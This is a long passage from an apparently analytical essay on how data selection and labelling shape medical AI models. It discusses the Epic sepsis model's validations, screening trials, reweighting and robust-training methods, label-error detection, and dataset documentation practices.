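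Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and about 12% of these patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

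Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. Whether that justifies the interruptions depends on what staff would otherwise have done with the time.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap in accuracy to how Epic labelled sepsis. Epic used cases billed as sepsis, although billing varies between hospitals and departments, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Hospitals wanted a warning about cases clinicians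 had not yet noticed. Singh did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently.

The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of such leaks across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan by discarding predictions made too late to be useful.

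| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Some of the fall occurs because hospitals have less data on a patient early in a stay. But 0.47 is no better than guessing, and in 84.8% of sepsis cases the signs of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations of this first version with AUROCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

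Epic and the hospitals each had part of the knowledge needed to foresee the problem. Epic knew how it had built the label, and the hospitals knew how their departments billed and how often their doctors missed sepsis. A hospital could also have found the fault from its own records, as Michigan did, but many hospitals install such tools without testing them first.

### Better care from a weak model

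The same version of the model appears to have helped patients at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. From August to December 2019, researchers there randomly assigned emergency patients to care with Epic's alerts or to standard care with the alerts silenced, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The final analysis covered 598 patients. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as physicians, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Early-warning system for sepsis shown to improve survival rates* (2021).

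Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours in the other group. Over 28 days, they spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, against 22.5 in the other group. These figures come from *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review.

The trial measured whether care improved, not how well the model ranked patients, so it does not contradict the Michigan results. An alert about a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis adds no information, but it may still get the drug out of the pharmacy sooner. The trial, which took place at a single centre, tested the alert and the pharmacist's notification together, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the model.

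### A new label and local training

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new label follows Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ failure. Sepsis-3 existed by 2016, two years before Epic released the first model, although Epic said the definition did not exist when it developed that model. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before use, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

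Both changes concern data selection, and the new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version scored higher at every site. When the researchers set the new model to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. Epic changed the label, the type of model and the training data at once, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped most.

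Some of the old difficulties remain. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could miss many patients or get far too many alerts. The model also needs a blood count to make reliable predictions in the first hour. At Michigan, about 30% of patients with sepsis developed it within that hour, before a blood count was available.

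A high overall score can also reflect an easy mix of patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained copy of the new version on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure is higher because 68% of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of them had sepsis.

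The new label still depends on what doctors do. A patient counts as having a suspected infection only if someone orders a culture and antibiotics, so an untreated case never enters the data. Dutta and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with two other official definitions of sepsis. Among the same patients, there were 5,832 cases by Sepsis-3, 3,881 by a public-health definition and 2,366 by one used for hospital quality reports. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition.

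The label also does not always match the time when a warning would help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the onset defined by Sepsis-3. A model's warning could therefore come before the official onset and still be late. The results from the four health systems are more encouraging. When the new model correctly predicted sepsis, its median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians had recognised the illness.

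Hospitals have been slow to switch to the new version of Epic's model. By August 2025, Epic had offered this better version for three years, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Breast screening in Sweden

AI has done well in breast screening, where the data are unusually good. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer.

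Screening programmes provide much of what the sepsis model lacked. In breast screening, trained staff take standard views on purpose-built machines, so the images in use resemble those a developer can train on. The programme invites a defined group of women, so it is clear whom the model will be used on. Follow-up supplies the labels. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious finding is cancer, and if a woman with a normal result is diagnosed before the next round, that reveals a cancer the screening did not find. The Thai programme also had a defined population, from a national diabetes registry, but its photographs varied too much.

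Even these labels need careful interpretation. For every 100 cancers in the Swedish control group, about 74 were found at screening and 26 appeared between rounds. Cancers between rounds were 12% less common with AI, or about 23 for every 100 cancers in the control group. If those 23 are 19.5% of the cancers in the AI group, that group had about 118 in total, 95 of them found at screening. Screening with AI therefore found about 21 more cancers, but only about three fewer appeared between rounds, a difference that was not statistically significant.

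Most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, since some would have grown later, but others might never have caused harm. A biopsy accurately shows whether a woman has cancer, but not whether she will benefit from the diagnosis.

### Maternal risk in Nigeria

*Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies* of a model that estimates pregnant women's health risks from features such as age, blood pressure and blood glucose. Its developers trained it on Asian benchmark datasets. When researchers ran it on 382 records from three hospitals in southwestern Nigeria, its AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.865. At 80% specificity, the model missed about four in every 100 high-risk women in the original data and about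 26 in every 100 in the Nigerian records.

The average gap between predicted and observed risk also grew, from 4.5 to 23.4 percentage points. In the third of women with the highest blood glucose, the AUROC was 0.581, and the model wrongly flagged two thirds of those who were not at high risk. This group contains only about 127 women, so the margin of error for its AUROC is wide (0.430 to 0.732), and the model may have done no better than chance or may have retained some skill.

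The choice of training data made as much difference as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on one public source scored 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while those trained on another scored 0.816. The team also had to remove 1,987 duplicate records, a problem that also affected the COVID-19 imaging models.

Technical changes fixed part of the problem. Simple recalibration, which adjusts predicted risks to match what happens locally, preserved performance better, and so did a simpler type of model. But raising or lowering every prediction by the same rule doesn't change the order of the patients, so it can't help where the model ranks women wrongly. It may rank them wrongly because, for example, the hospitals measure glucose at a different time after meals or judge risk on other grounds. The 382 records alone may not show the reason, but the midwives who filled them in might know it.

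### Data faults and workflow faults

We can separate faults in the workflow from faults in the data by asking which would remain if the model were perfect. The Thai patients would still wait for the internet connection, and a doctor could still ignore a correct sepsis alert, so those faults are in the workflow. The data faults would remain even if staff acted on every alert at once. Epic's first model would still reproduce the habits of clinicians and billing departments, and the maternal-risk model would still misjudge women with high glucose.

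Some faults have both a technical and an organisational fix. In Thailand, either better lighting or a model trained on dim photographs would have reduced the number of rejected images. Michigan could take blood sooner, or Epic could build a model that doesn't need the blood count. Asking whether such faults are technical or organisational will not produce an answer. It is more useful to ask which fix costs less and who has to pay for it.

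These few cases can't show how common either kind of fault is, because whatever made most of them famous also made them well documented. Researchers examined Epic's model because hundreds of hospitals used it. The Thai clinics became widely known because Google studied its own product, published the awkward results and attracted press coverage. Probably nobody writes a paper when a small clinic quietly stops using a poor model, and a model that works without incident may also get little attention. The famous cases could therefore make failure look either more or less common than it is.

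They probably exaggerate how often faults get repaired, since a company has more reason to fix a model that outsiders have criticised in public. The good results have been selected too. Google helped to fund the Thai accuracy study, and its employees co-wrote the Indian one. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a company with worse results might not have published them. To find out how often medical models fail in use, researchers would have to pick deployments at random, much as Brant and colleagues picked patients.

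## How far can technical methods choose or repair the data?

The supplier's records are 90% urban, while half of our clinic's patients are rural. The supplier could correct for this in an afternoon, without collecting new records, by giving each rural record more weight in training. Methods of this kind are the strongest argument for treating data selection as a technical problem, because they take little work and come with proofs that they work under stated conditions.

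### Making some records count for more

Importance weighting gives each record a weight equal to how common that kind of patient is in the population where the model will be used, divided by how common that kind is in the training data.

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, set out why this works. Let ℓ(x, y) be the model's loss on a patient. The average weighted loss on the training data is the sum, over all x and y, of

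p_train(x) × p(y | x) × w(x) × ℓ(x, y).

Since p_train(x) × w(x) = p_use(x), this sum equals the average loss over the population in which the model will be used. Training on the weighted records therefore optimises the model for the patients in that population.

Suppose the supplier has 1,000 records, 900 urban and 100 rural. Each urban record gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each rural record gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. One rural record now counts as much as nine urban ones. If the supplier weights its test set in the same way, the score falls from 92.5% to 82.5%, which is the score the clinic will see.

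Weighting makes the score less precise, because half of the result now depends on 100 people. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000² / 2,778, or 360. The weighted score is about as precise as one from 360 patients drawn at random from the clinic, assuming that errors vary equally in both groups.

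The supplier can also use this calculation to decide which data to buy. Another 100 urban records would raise the effective sample from 360 to 364, while another 100 rural records would raise it to about 655. Adding only urban records could never raise the effective sample above 400.

Medical records have hundreds of features, and matching the clinic on more of them can make the effective sample smaller. Suppose half of the clinic's rural patients are over 70, but only ten of the supplier's 100 rural records are of patients that old. If the supplier matches rural patients on age as well, each of those ten records gets a weight of 25, and the effective sample falls to about 138. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that matching on more features can never raise the effective sample size in the limit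 of a large dataset.

Developers can limit the damage by accepting some bias. One method that Kimura and Hino describe raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, a rural record counts as three urban ones and the effective sample size rises to 800, but the model now trains as if a quarter of the clinic's patients were rural.

The method fails completely when a group is absent from the data. With no rural records, the rural weight would be 0.5 divided by zero. With only a few, the weights can still be very large. Much of the theory assumes that the weights have an upper limit or that developers know them exactly. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) is a recent attempt to do without both assumptions.

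Weighting also can't correct for a changed relation between features and outcome, because the derivation assumes the same p(y | x) in both places. The supplier's 100 rural patients all reached the city hospital. If people who make a two-hour journey differ in unrecorded ways from those who stay at home, counting each traveller five times won't correct for the difference. In terms of the selection indicator S, the correct weight is P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x), and it works only if entry into the records depends on the recorded features alone.

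Reweighting the data doesn't correct wrong labels either. If a model is trained to predict emergency admissions, it still predicts admissions after reweighting, even when that is the wrong outcome to predict. The same limits applied when the city of Amsterdam reweighted the data for its welfare model.

### Which errors more data can remove

If reweighting isn't enough, the supplier may consider buying more data, and it would help to know beforehand whether this will work. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) approaches this question by splitting a model's error for each group into three parts.

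| Part of the error | What it is | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Error from the luck of which records happened to be in the training set | More records from the group |
| Bias | Error because this type of model cannot fit the group's true pattern | A more flexible model |
| Noise | Error that even the best possible rule would make with these features | New features |

For squared error, the gap between two groups is the difference in noise plus the difference in bias plus the difference in variance. At our clinic the model is wrong for 30% of rural patients and 5% of urban ones, a gap of 25 points. The supplier can train on larger and larger samples of its records, plot the error for each group, and extend the curve. If the rural curve levels off at 20%, more rural records of the same kind can remove at most ten points. To reduce the rest, the supplier needs a different model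 or a new feature, such as travel time to the hospital.

Chen and colleagues tried this on census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. Their model missed high earners more often among women than among men, and this gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. But among executives and managers, it missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The gap was much smaller in other jobs. The researchers suggest that the recorded features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case dividing management jobs into finer categories might help.

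When researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, the error rate among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. This finding gives a hospital better guidance than a general call for diversity, because the hospital can look for more data on cancer patients in particular.

The method has two limits. First, Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in the labels, so a model could have a small gap by this measure and still predict the wrong thing for everyone. Second, noise is hard to separate from bias. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that both depend on the best possible rule, which developers usually don't have. The supplier can measure how much its models vary, but often has to guess whether to address the remaining error with a new model or a new question on the form.

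Adding new features to a model can cause problems when only some patients have data for them. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) simulated such updates at two hospitals. Patients without the new data lost their places on alert lists to patients who had been tested. Using separate alert thresholds for the two groups undid most of the loss with almost no downside, so in this case technical methods found the problem and largely fixed it.

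### Dividing a sample among groups

A supplier with money for a fixed number of new records also has to decide whom to include. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model the error for group g as

σ_g² × n_g^(−p) + τ_g² × n^(−q) + δ_g,

where n_g is the number of records from that group and n is the total. The first term falls only with the group's own records, the middle one falls with anybody's, and δ_g stays however much data the supplier buys. Under this model, the sample that minimises the average error over the whole population gives each group a share proportional to

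(γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)),

where γ_g is the group's share of the population.

If 10% of a health service's patients are rural, p is 1 and σ is the same for both groups, the shares are proportional to √0.1 and √0.9, so 25% of the sample should be rural. This split is best even if the service cares only about its overall score, because the first few hundred records from a small group improve the model more than another few hundred from a large one.

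The formula is hard to use in practice. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to plan a larger collection. On average over ten trials, their plans did better for the worse-served group than equal or proportional samples. But for a new sample of 40,000, the recommended share for one type of book ranged from almost nothing to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot.

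Later work questions whether a group's share of the data always matters. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the size of the training set fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not it had trained on any, but a skin-lesion model was almost ten points less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none from that source. Neither a group's rarity nor a model's poor initial results on that group reliably predicted whether more of the group's data would help.

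Their explanation concerns the model's internal representation, the set of numbers into which it converts an image before giving an answer. They illustrate it with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. If the digits come in red and green, a model trained only on green ones can still sort the red ones, because colour doesn't affect how it recognises a digit, but a model trained without digits above five does badly on them. So a developer can measure how far apart two groups lie in the representation and spend money on balancing only the groups that are well separated.

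Alloula and colleagues tested this on two radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Balancing the data by type of view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect, as the measurement had predicted.

This result weakens the common view that unrepresentative data always harm the missing group, at least for images. It is weaker evidence about our clinic, where rural patients use the hospital differently and no feature records this. Alloula and colleagues also warn that companies could use their result as an excuse not to collect data on marginalised groups.

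### Training for the group that does worst

A developer can change the training objective instead of the data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a small group contributes little. Group-robust training minimises the loss of the group whose loss is currently highest. At the clinic, it would focus on reducing the loss for rural patients until that loss fell to the urban level or stopped falling.

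Rolf and colleagues compared group-robust training with reweighting on two image tasks and found that group-robust training reduced the groups' errors more. Both methods helped most when one group was very small, and less when the sample was already well divided between groups. Neither helped as much as dividing the sample well. On the non-image data, reweighting had little effect in two tasks and made predictions of book ratings worse.

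The best-known test of robust training is WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021. It tests models on differences between training and test data that arise in real use, such as a new hospital, country or group of users. Ordinary models did much worse after these shifts, and the methods designed to prevent this mostly failed to close the gap. When models were trained to detect tumours in tissue slides, ordinary training gave about 93% accuracy at hospitals in the training data and about 70% at a new one. Group-robust training gave about 68% at the new hospital. This method can protect groups in the training data, but it can't minimise the loss at a hospital missing from that data.

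Developers must also know who belongs to which group, and many organisations don't record this. A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupation but be unable to store their ethnicity. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *Beyond Internal Data*. They combine the bank's data with a census table of occupation and ethnicity, work out the ways the two could fit together, and calculate the model's fairness under each.

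In 25,000 simulated cases, the resulting range always contained the true value. The midpoint was less useful. For a ratio that equals 1 when both groups are approved equally often, the midpoint's error averaged almost zero but had a spread of 0.41, so a single bank that reported only the midpoint could be far from the true ratio. The researchers tested the method on three yes-or-no variables, and the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of variables.

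### When extra data makes a model worse

Collecting the right records is slow, so hospitals often use records from other hospitals. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) tested this practice with data from 12 American hospitals, using models that predict death in intensive care. They trained on 1,500 patients from one hospital, added 1,500 from another, and tested on 400 from the original hospital. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01.

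Extra records reduce chance errors, but records from a different kind of hospital bias the model towards patients it won't be used on. To predict which effect would be larger, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart. If it can't, the hospitals are similar. The classifier's score also gives an estimate of the importance weight. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of patients from each place and gives a certain kind of patient a probability s of coming from our clinic, that kind is s / (1 − s) times as common at the clinic as in the other hospital.

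At hospital 199, the AUROC was 0.842 with the hospital's own data, 0.855 after adding data from the three most similar hospitals, and 0.826 after adding data from the three least similar. Differences between hospitals in patients' age, sex and race did not significantly predict how well a model would transfer.

At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals improved the overall score but lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. These swings are probably due to the small size of the groups. Hospital 199 had 42 black patients among 2,529, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven.

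*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 paper, used the same hospitals to test the obvious ways of choosing a source to help a particular ethnic group. These were to pick the source with the highest share of that group, the largest number of its patients, or the closest match to the target hospital. None reliably predicted an improvement. The similarity score had been only a modest guide in 2024, with a correlation of −0.30 between distance and performance at the new hospital, so its failure for small groups isn't very surprising.

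A better predictor was whether the new data brought the model's predicted death rate closer to the group's true rate. The relation is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts twice as many deaths as occur must be wrong about many patients. To calculate this predictor, the developer also needs to know who died at the target hospital, and a hospital with that information can test each candidate source directly.

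Tan and colleagues conclude that developers generally do best by choosing a good source and then calibrating the model's predicted risks. Their average results are more mixed. With the best source, calibration increased the gain for white patients from 2.3 to 2.8 points but reduced it for black patients from 4.2 to 3.4. With the worst source, it increased the loss for black patients from 4.1 to 5.9. This may be because the 200 patients used for calibration came from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data.

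Borrowing data can fail even in favourable conditions. In *When More is Less* (2023), researchers added data from the hospital where they would test the model, and accuracy for the worst-served group still fell in 43% of cases. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) reports a clearer failure. A model trained on one screening dataset had an AUROC of 0.737. Adding abnormal images from either of two outside collections lowered it to 0.644 or 0.640, and adding both lowered it to 0.620. Since the added images were all abnormal, a model could learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease, as the COVID-19 models had.

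Hospitals don't need to stop pooling data, but a supplier can't assume that a larger dataset is better. The only dependable way to find out is to test the trained model on labelled data from patients in the place where it will be used.

### Finding labels that are wrong

Those labels may also contain errors, and software can find many of them. A common method divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to predict the labels in the part left out. If the model is confident that a picture shows a dog and the label is "cat", the software flags the picture for a person to check.

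*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied this method to the test sets of ten widely used benchmarks and estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. People who reviewed the flagged examples agreed that about half of them were errors. If one label in thirty is wrong, that is about fifteen times as many errors as they would find by checking the same number of examples at random.

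In the interviews by Gopinath and colleagues, the team with too many laser scans to inspect uses the same idea. It treats an unusually high loss on a scan as a sign that the annotation is wrong, and annotators relabel the scan before the next round of training.

Gopinath and colleagues call it circular to check labels with a model that learned from them. The model inherits the annotators' blind spots, so faults it never learned to recognise go back into the training data. They point out that judging whether the data is good then means judging whether the checker's own data is good.

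How much this matters depends on whether the errors are random. If tired annotators occasionally click the wrong button, most similar examples still have the right label, and the mistakes stand out. But the client who tells annotators to label blurred photographs of skin marks "harmless" introduces a consistent error. If annotators follow that instruction for 950 of 1,000 blurred tumours and label the other 50 correctly, a model trained on these labels learns that blurred marks are harmless. It will flag the 50 correct labels as suspicious and pass the 950 wrong ones. If nobody reviews the flagged images, the automatic correction makes the data worse.

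The same applies to labels that come from an institution's habits. The first Epic model learned to predict when doctors recognise sepsis, so it would have been a poor way to check whether they had recognised it in time. To check such labels, somebody needs evidence from outside them, such as a second diagnosis, a laboratory result or a register of deaths.

Artificial data can have a similar fault. One practitioner told Gopinath and colleagues that when a team generates examples from only a few real ones, the new points cluster around the originals, so the dataset looks bigger but still contains little information about the boundary between classes. Another practitioner, however, trusted artificial depth measurements more than real ones taken outdoors, because the real sensors were unreliable and the artificial scenes were exact. Generated data work well when the team already understands the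 process being simulated, but hardly anyone understands how a rural patient decides to go to hospital.

### Automatic selection for language models

Automatic data selection has been most successful in training large language models, which learn mostly from web text. Their developers have far more data than they can use. Simple filters remove duplicates and pages that are too short or garbled. Similarity methods score every page by how closely it resembles a set of good examples. Learned selectors use trial runs to estimate which pages improve the finished model, and keep those.

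*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) tested data selection in a controlled experiment. It gave every team the same 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, the same training procedure and the same 53 tests, so teams could compete only on which text they kept. The strongest baseline used a small classifier trained to tell helpful answers and explanations from ordinary web pages, and kept roughly the tenth of the text it scored highest. A model trained on that text scored 64% on a broad knowledge exam, 6.6 points above the previous best model with open data, and used 40% less computation.

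In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), Mizrahi and colleagues targeted the tests more directly by ranking web pages by their similarity to benchmark examples. They trained more than 500 models and found that this selection matched the DataComp-LM baseline with about half the computation. The method resembles importance weighting, in which a developer also compares the available data with a target and favours what the target has more of.

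Our clinic's supplier can't easily repeat this success. Models of patient records are small enough to retrain many times, and Shen and colleagues trained more than 28,000 of them, but the results are hard to measure. Researchers can run 53 tests on a language model as soon as training ends, while the clinic has to wait twelve months to learn who had an emergency admission. Even then there may be few cases to count. Most of the 12 hospitals had death rates of 5% to 10%, so a test set of 400 patients contains 20 to 40 deaths. A single test of that size can't reliably distinguish an AUROC of 0.842 from one of 0.855.

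Language-model developers can also throw away nine tenths of their data and still have plenty left. A supplier with 100 rural records can't.

The main limitation is that these methods take the benchmark as given. Software can search for data that raise the score on whatever test developers choose, and it does so just as efficiently when the test measures the wrong thing. If the American health systems that wanted to find the sickest patients had used such a selector with cost as the target, it would have found the best data for predicting cost, not for identifying illness.

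### Broad pretraining and AI agents

Models pretrained on very large collections might make data selection less important, because they have already been trained on many kinds of case. There is good evidence for this in tissue slides. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) used features from a pretrained model to classify images of stomach tissue. The researchers could add a new hospital using ten unlabelled slides and no retraining, and the AUROC was within 0.001 of the result with all of the hospital's slides. Using the average of the other hospitals' slides in place of the new hospital's own lowered the AUROC by only about 0.002.

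This is much more practical than collecting and labelling hundreds of slides at each site. But the AUROC at new hospitals was about 0.83, and more unlabelled slides didn't raise it, so something other than a shortage of unlabelled slides must cause the remaining errors. The radiology models that Alloula and colleagues tested also benefited from balanced imaging data, despite their million images. Pretrained models of health records still lose much of their performance when they move between institutions, probably because a billing code or an empty field, unlike a tissue sample, can mean something different in each.

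AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also catch faults that people don't have time to look for. Many of the faults described in earlier sections went unnoticed for this reason. An agent could trace every COVID-19 image back to its original collection and find that the healthy patients were small children. It could compare the supplier's records with a register of deaths, or read the old versions of a shelter's intake form and list the questions that had changed. These checks are tedious but have clear answers, and agents will probably make them practical to do routinely.

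Agents still need access to the evidence. A senior AI specialist told Gopinath and colleagues that agents can use an organisation's data only if it is available in a structured form through a software interface. The specialist said that the usual practice of having people approve each access request "didn't work before" and would certainly not work for agents. Somebody also has to be accountable for what an agent does with the data. Another interviewee distrusted agents' output because its origin was unclear, a complaint developers also make about undocumented datasets.

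Some of the evidence isn't in any file. The Toronto shelter worker who recorded no medical problems for a visibly weak client knew why the form was wrong. An agent could ask that worker about it, and might ask a better question than a busy developer would. But the worker would need time to answer and a reason to tell the truth about their own or a colleague's records.

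## Do organisational remedies work?

Organisational remedies include giving the Toronto shelter worker time to answer questions and a reason to be frank, documenting data, rewarding the people who improve it, bringing experts into a project early, and passing laws about data. Researchers have tested technical remedies by measuring whether models improve, and found that some make models worse. They should test organisational remedies the same way, by asking what each is supposed to change, whether people adopt it, and whether the models are better afterwards.

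### What goes into a datasheet

Developers often know little about data that others collected. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those that manufacturers supply with electronic components. The original proposal contains 57 questions, according to *CroissantMiner* (2026), a paper on automating such documentation.

Some of the questions concern the dataset's purpose. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) gives examples, such as why its makers created it, who paid for it and what people have used it for. Others concern its content. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists questions about when the makers collected the data, how they cleaned and labelled it, and whether a reader could identify individuals.

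Our clinic would learn from an accurate datasheet for the city hospital's records that 90% of the patients were urban and that the supplier had dropped everyone without a blood pressure reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that developers also explain how they filled blank cells and what the filled cells mean, because a later user may otherwise mistake them for real measurements. It proposes that organisations admit no training dataset to their registers without a datasheet.

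A datasheet can only contain what its author knows, so if the supplier has never heard that rural patients put off going to hospital, the datasheet won't mention it. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) makes a different criticism, that datasheets standardise the description of a dataset but don't measure its quality. An accurate datasheet for terrible data would still be useful if it stopped the clinic from buying the model.

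### How fully developers document their data

The best figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. It encourages them to write a dataset card, a shorter document similar to the datasheet. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. About 42% had no card, 27% had an empty one and 31% had a card with some text.

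Only 31% of the datasets were documented, but they accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% had something in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but popular datasets also tend to come from larger teams and get more questions from users, which could explain why their documentation is better.

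Our clinic would most need the section on biases, limitations and social impact. In the top 100 cards, that section made up 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up 70%. Authors who did write about limitations used about 98 words, so the section seems to be short on average mainly because many people skip it.

Yang and colleagues used software to look for section headings with text beneath them. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), researchers coded 321 cards by hand. Ten of the 19 subsections were empty in at least 57% of the cards, and only 18% of the cards described who had produced the source data.

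These figures are more than three years old. *CroissantMiner*, from October 2026, still cites Yang and colleagues as its evidence that gaps persist, so it provides no newer count.

Evidence that documentation changes decisions is much weaker than evidence about its use. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues, which found that interactive model cards helped users understand how a model behaves. That finding doesn't show whether dataset documentation has the same effect, or whether better understanding changes decisions. The clinic's manager might understand that the data are 90% urban and still buy the model because nobody sells a better one.

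### Rewards for data work

If developers neglect data because working on it goes unrewarded, the obvious remedy is to reward that work. In *Data Excellence for AI*, Aroyo, Lease and colleagues (2021) call for the same kinds of measures that software companies introduced after decades of expensive failures: code reviews, shared standards, better tools for finding errors, and incentives that favour careful checking over a hasty release.

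They propose four qualities to aim for. Maintainability means that people can keep a dataset in good order as it changes. Reliability means that repeating the collection would give consistent data. Fidelity is how well the data represent reality, and validity is how well the data explain what they are supposed to measure. The city hospital's records lack fidelity for our clinic because too few patients are rural, and they also lack validity if emergency admissions are a poor measure of serious illness.

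The paper reports on a 2020 workshop where one speaker, Peter Hallinan, defined excellence as the best trade-off between quality, cost and speed under fixed constraints. His definition is more realistic than asking for the best possible data, and it fits what the Korean practitioners said about choosing between speed and detail. But the paper is a proposal and contains no evidence that companies with better rewards build better models.

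Rewards have changed in some places, through the NeurIPS track for dataset papers and the new performance targets for documentation. Deng and colleagues describe teams that have revised annotators' pay, offered them mental health support and improved their contact with engineers. The companies that build the largest language models also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade training examples. Expert labelling creates other skilled jobs too. Quang Duong told the 2020 workshop that medical labelling requires managers to coordinate and train the experts and help write the grading guidelines.

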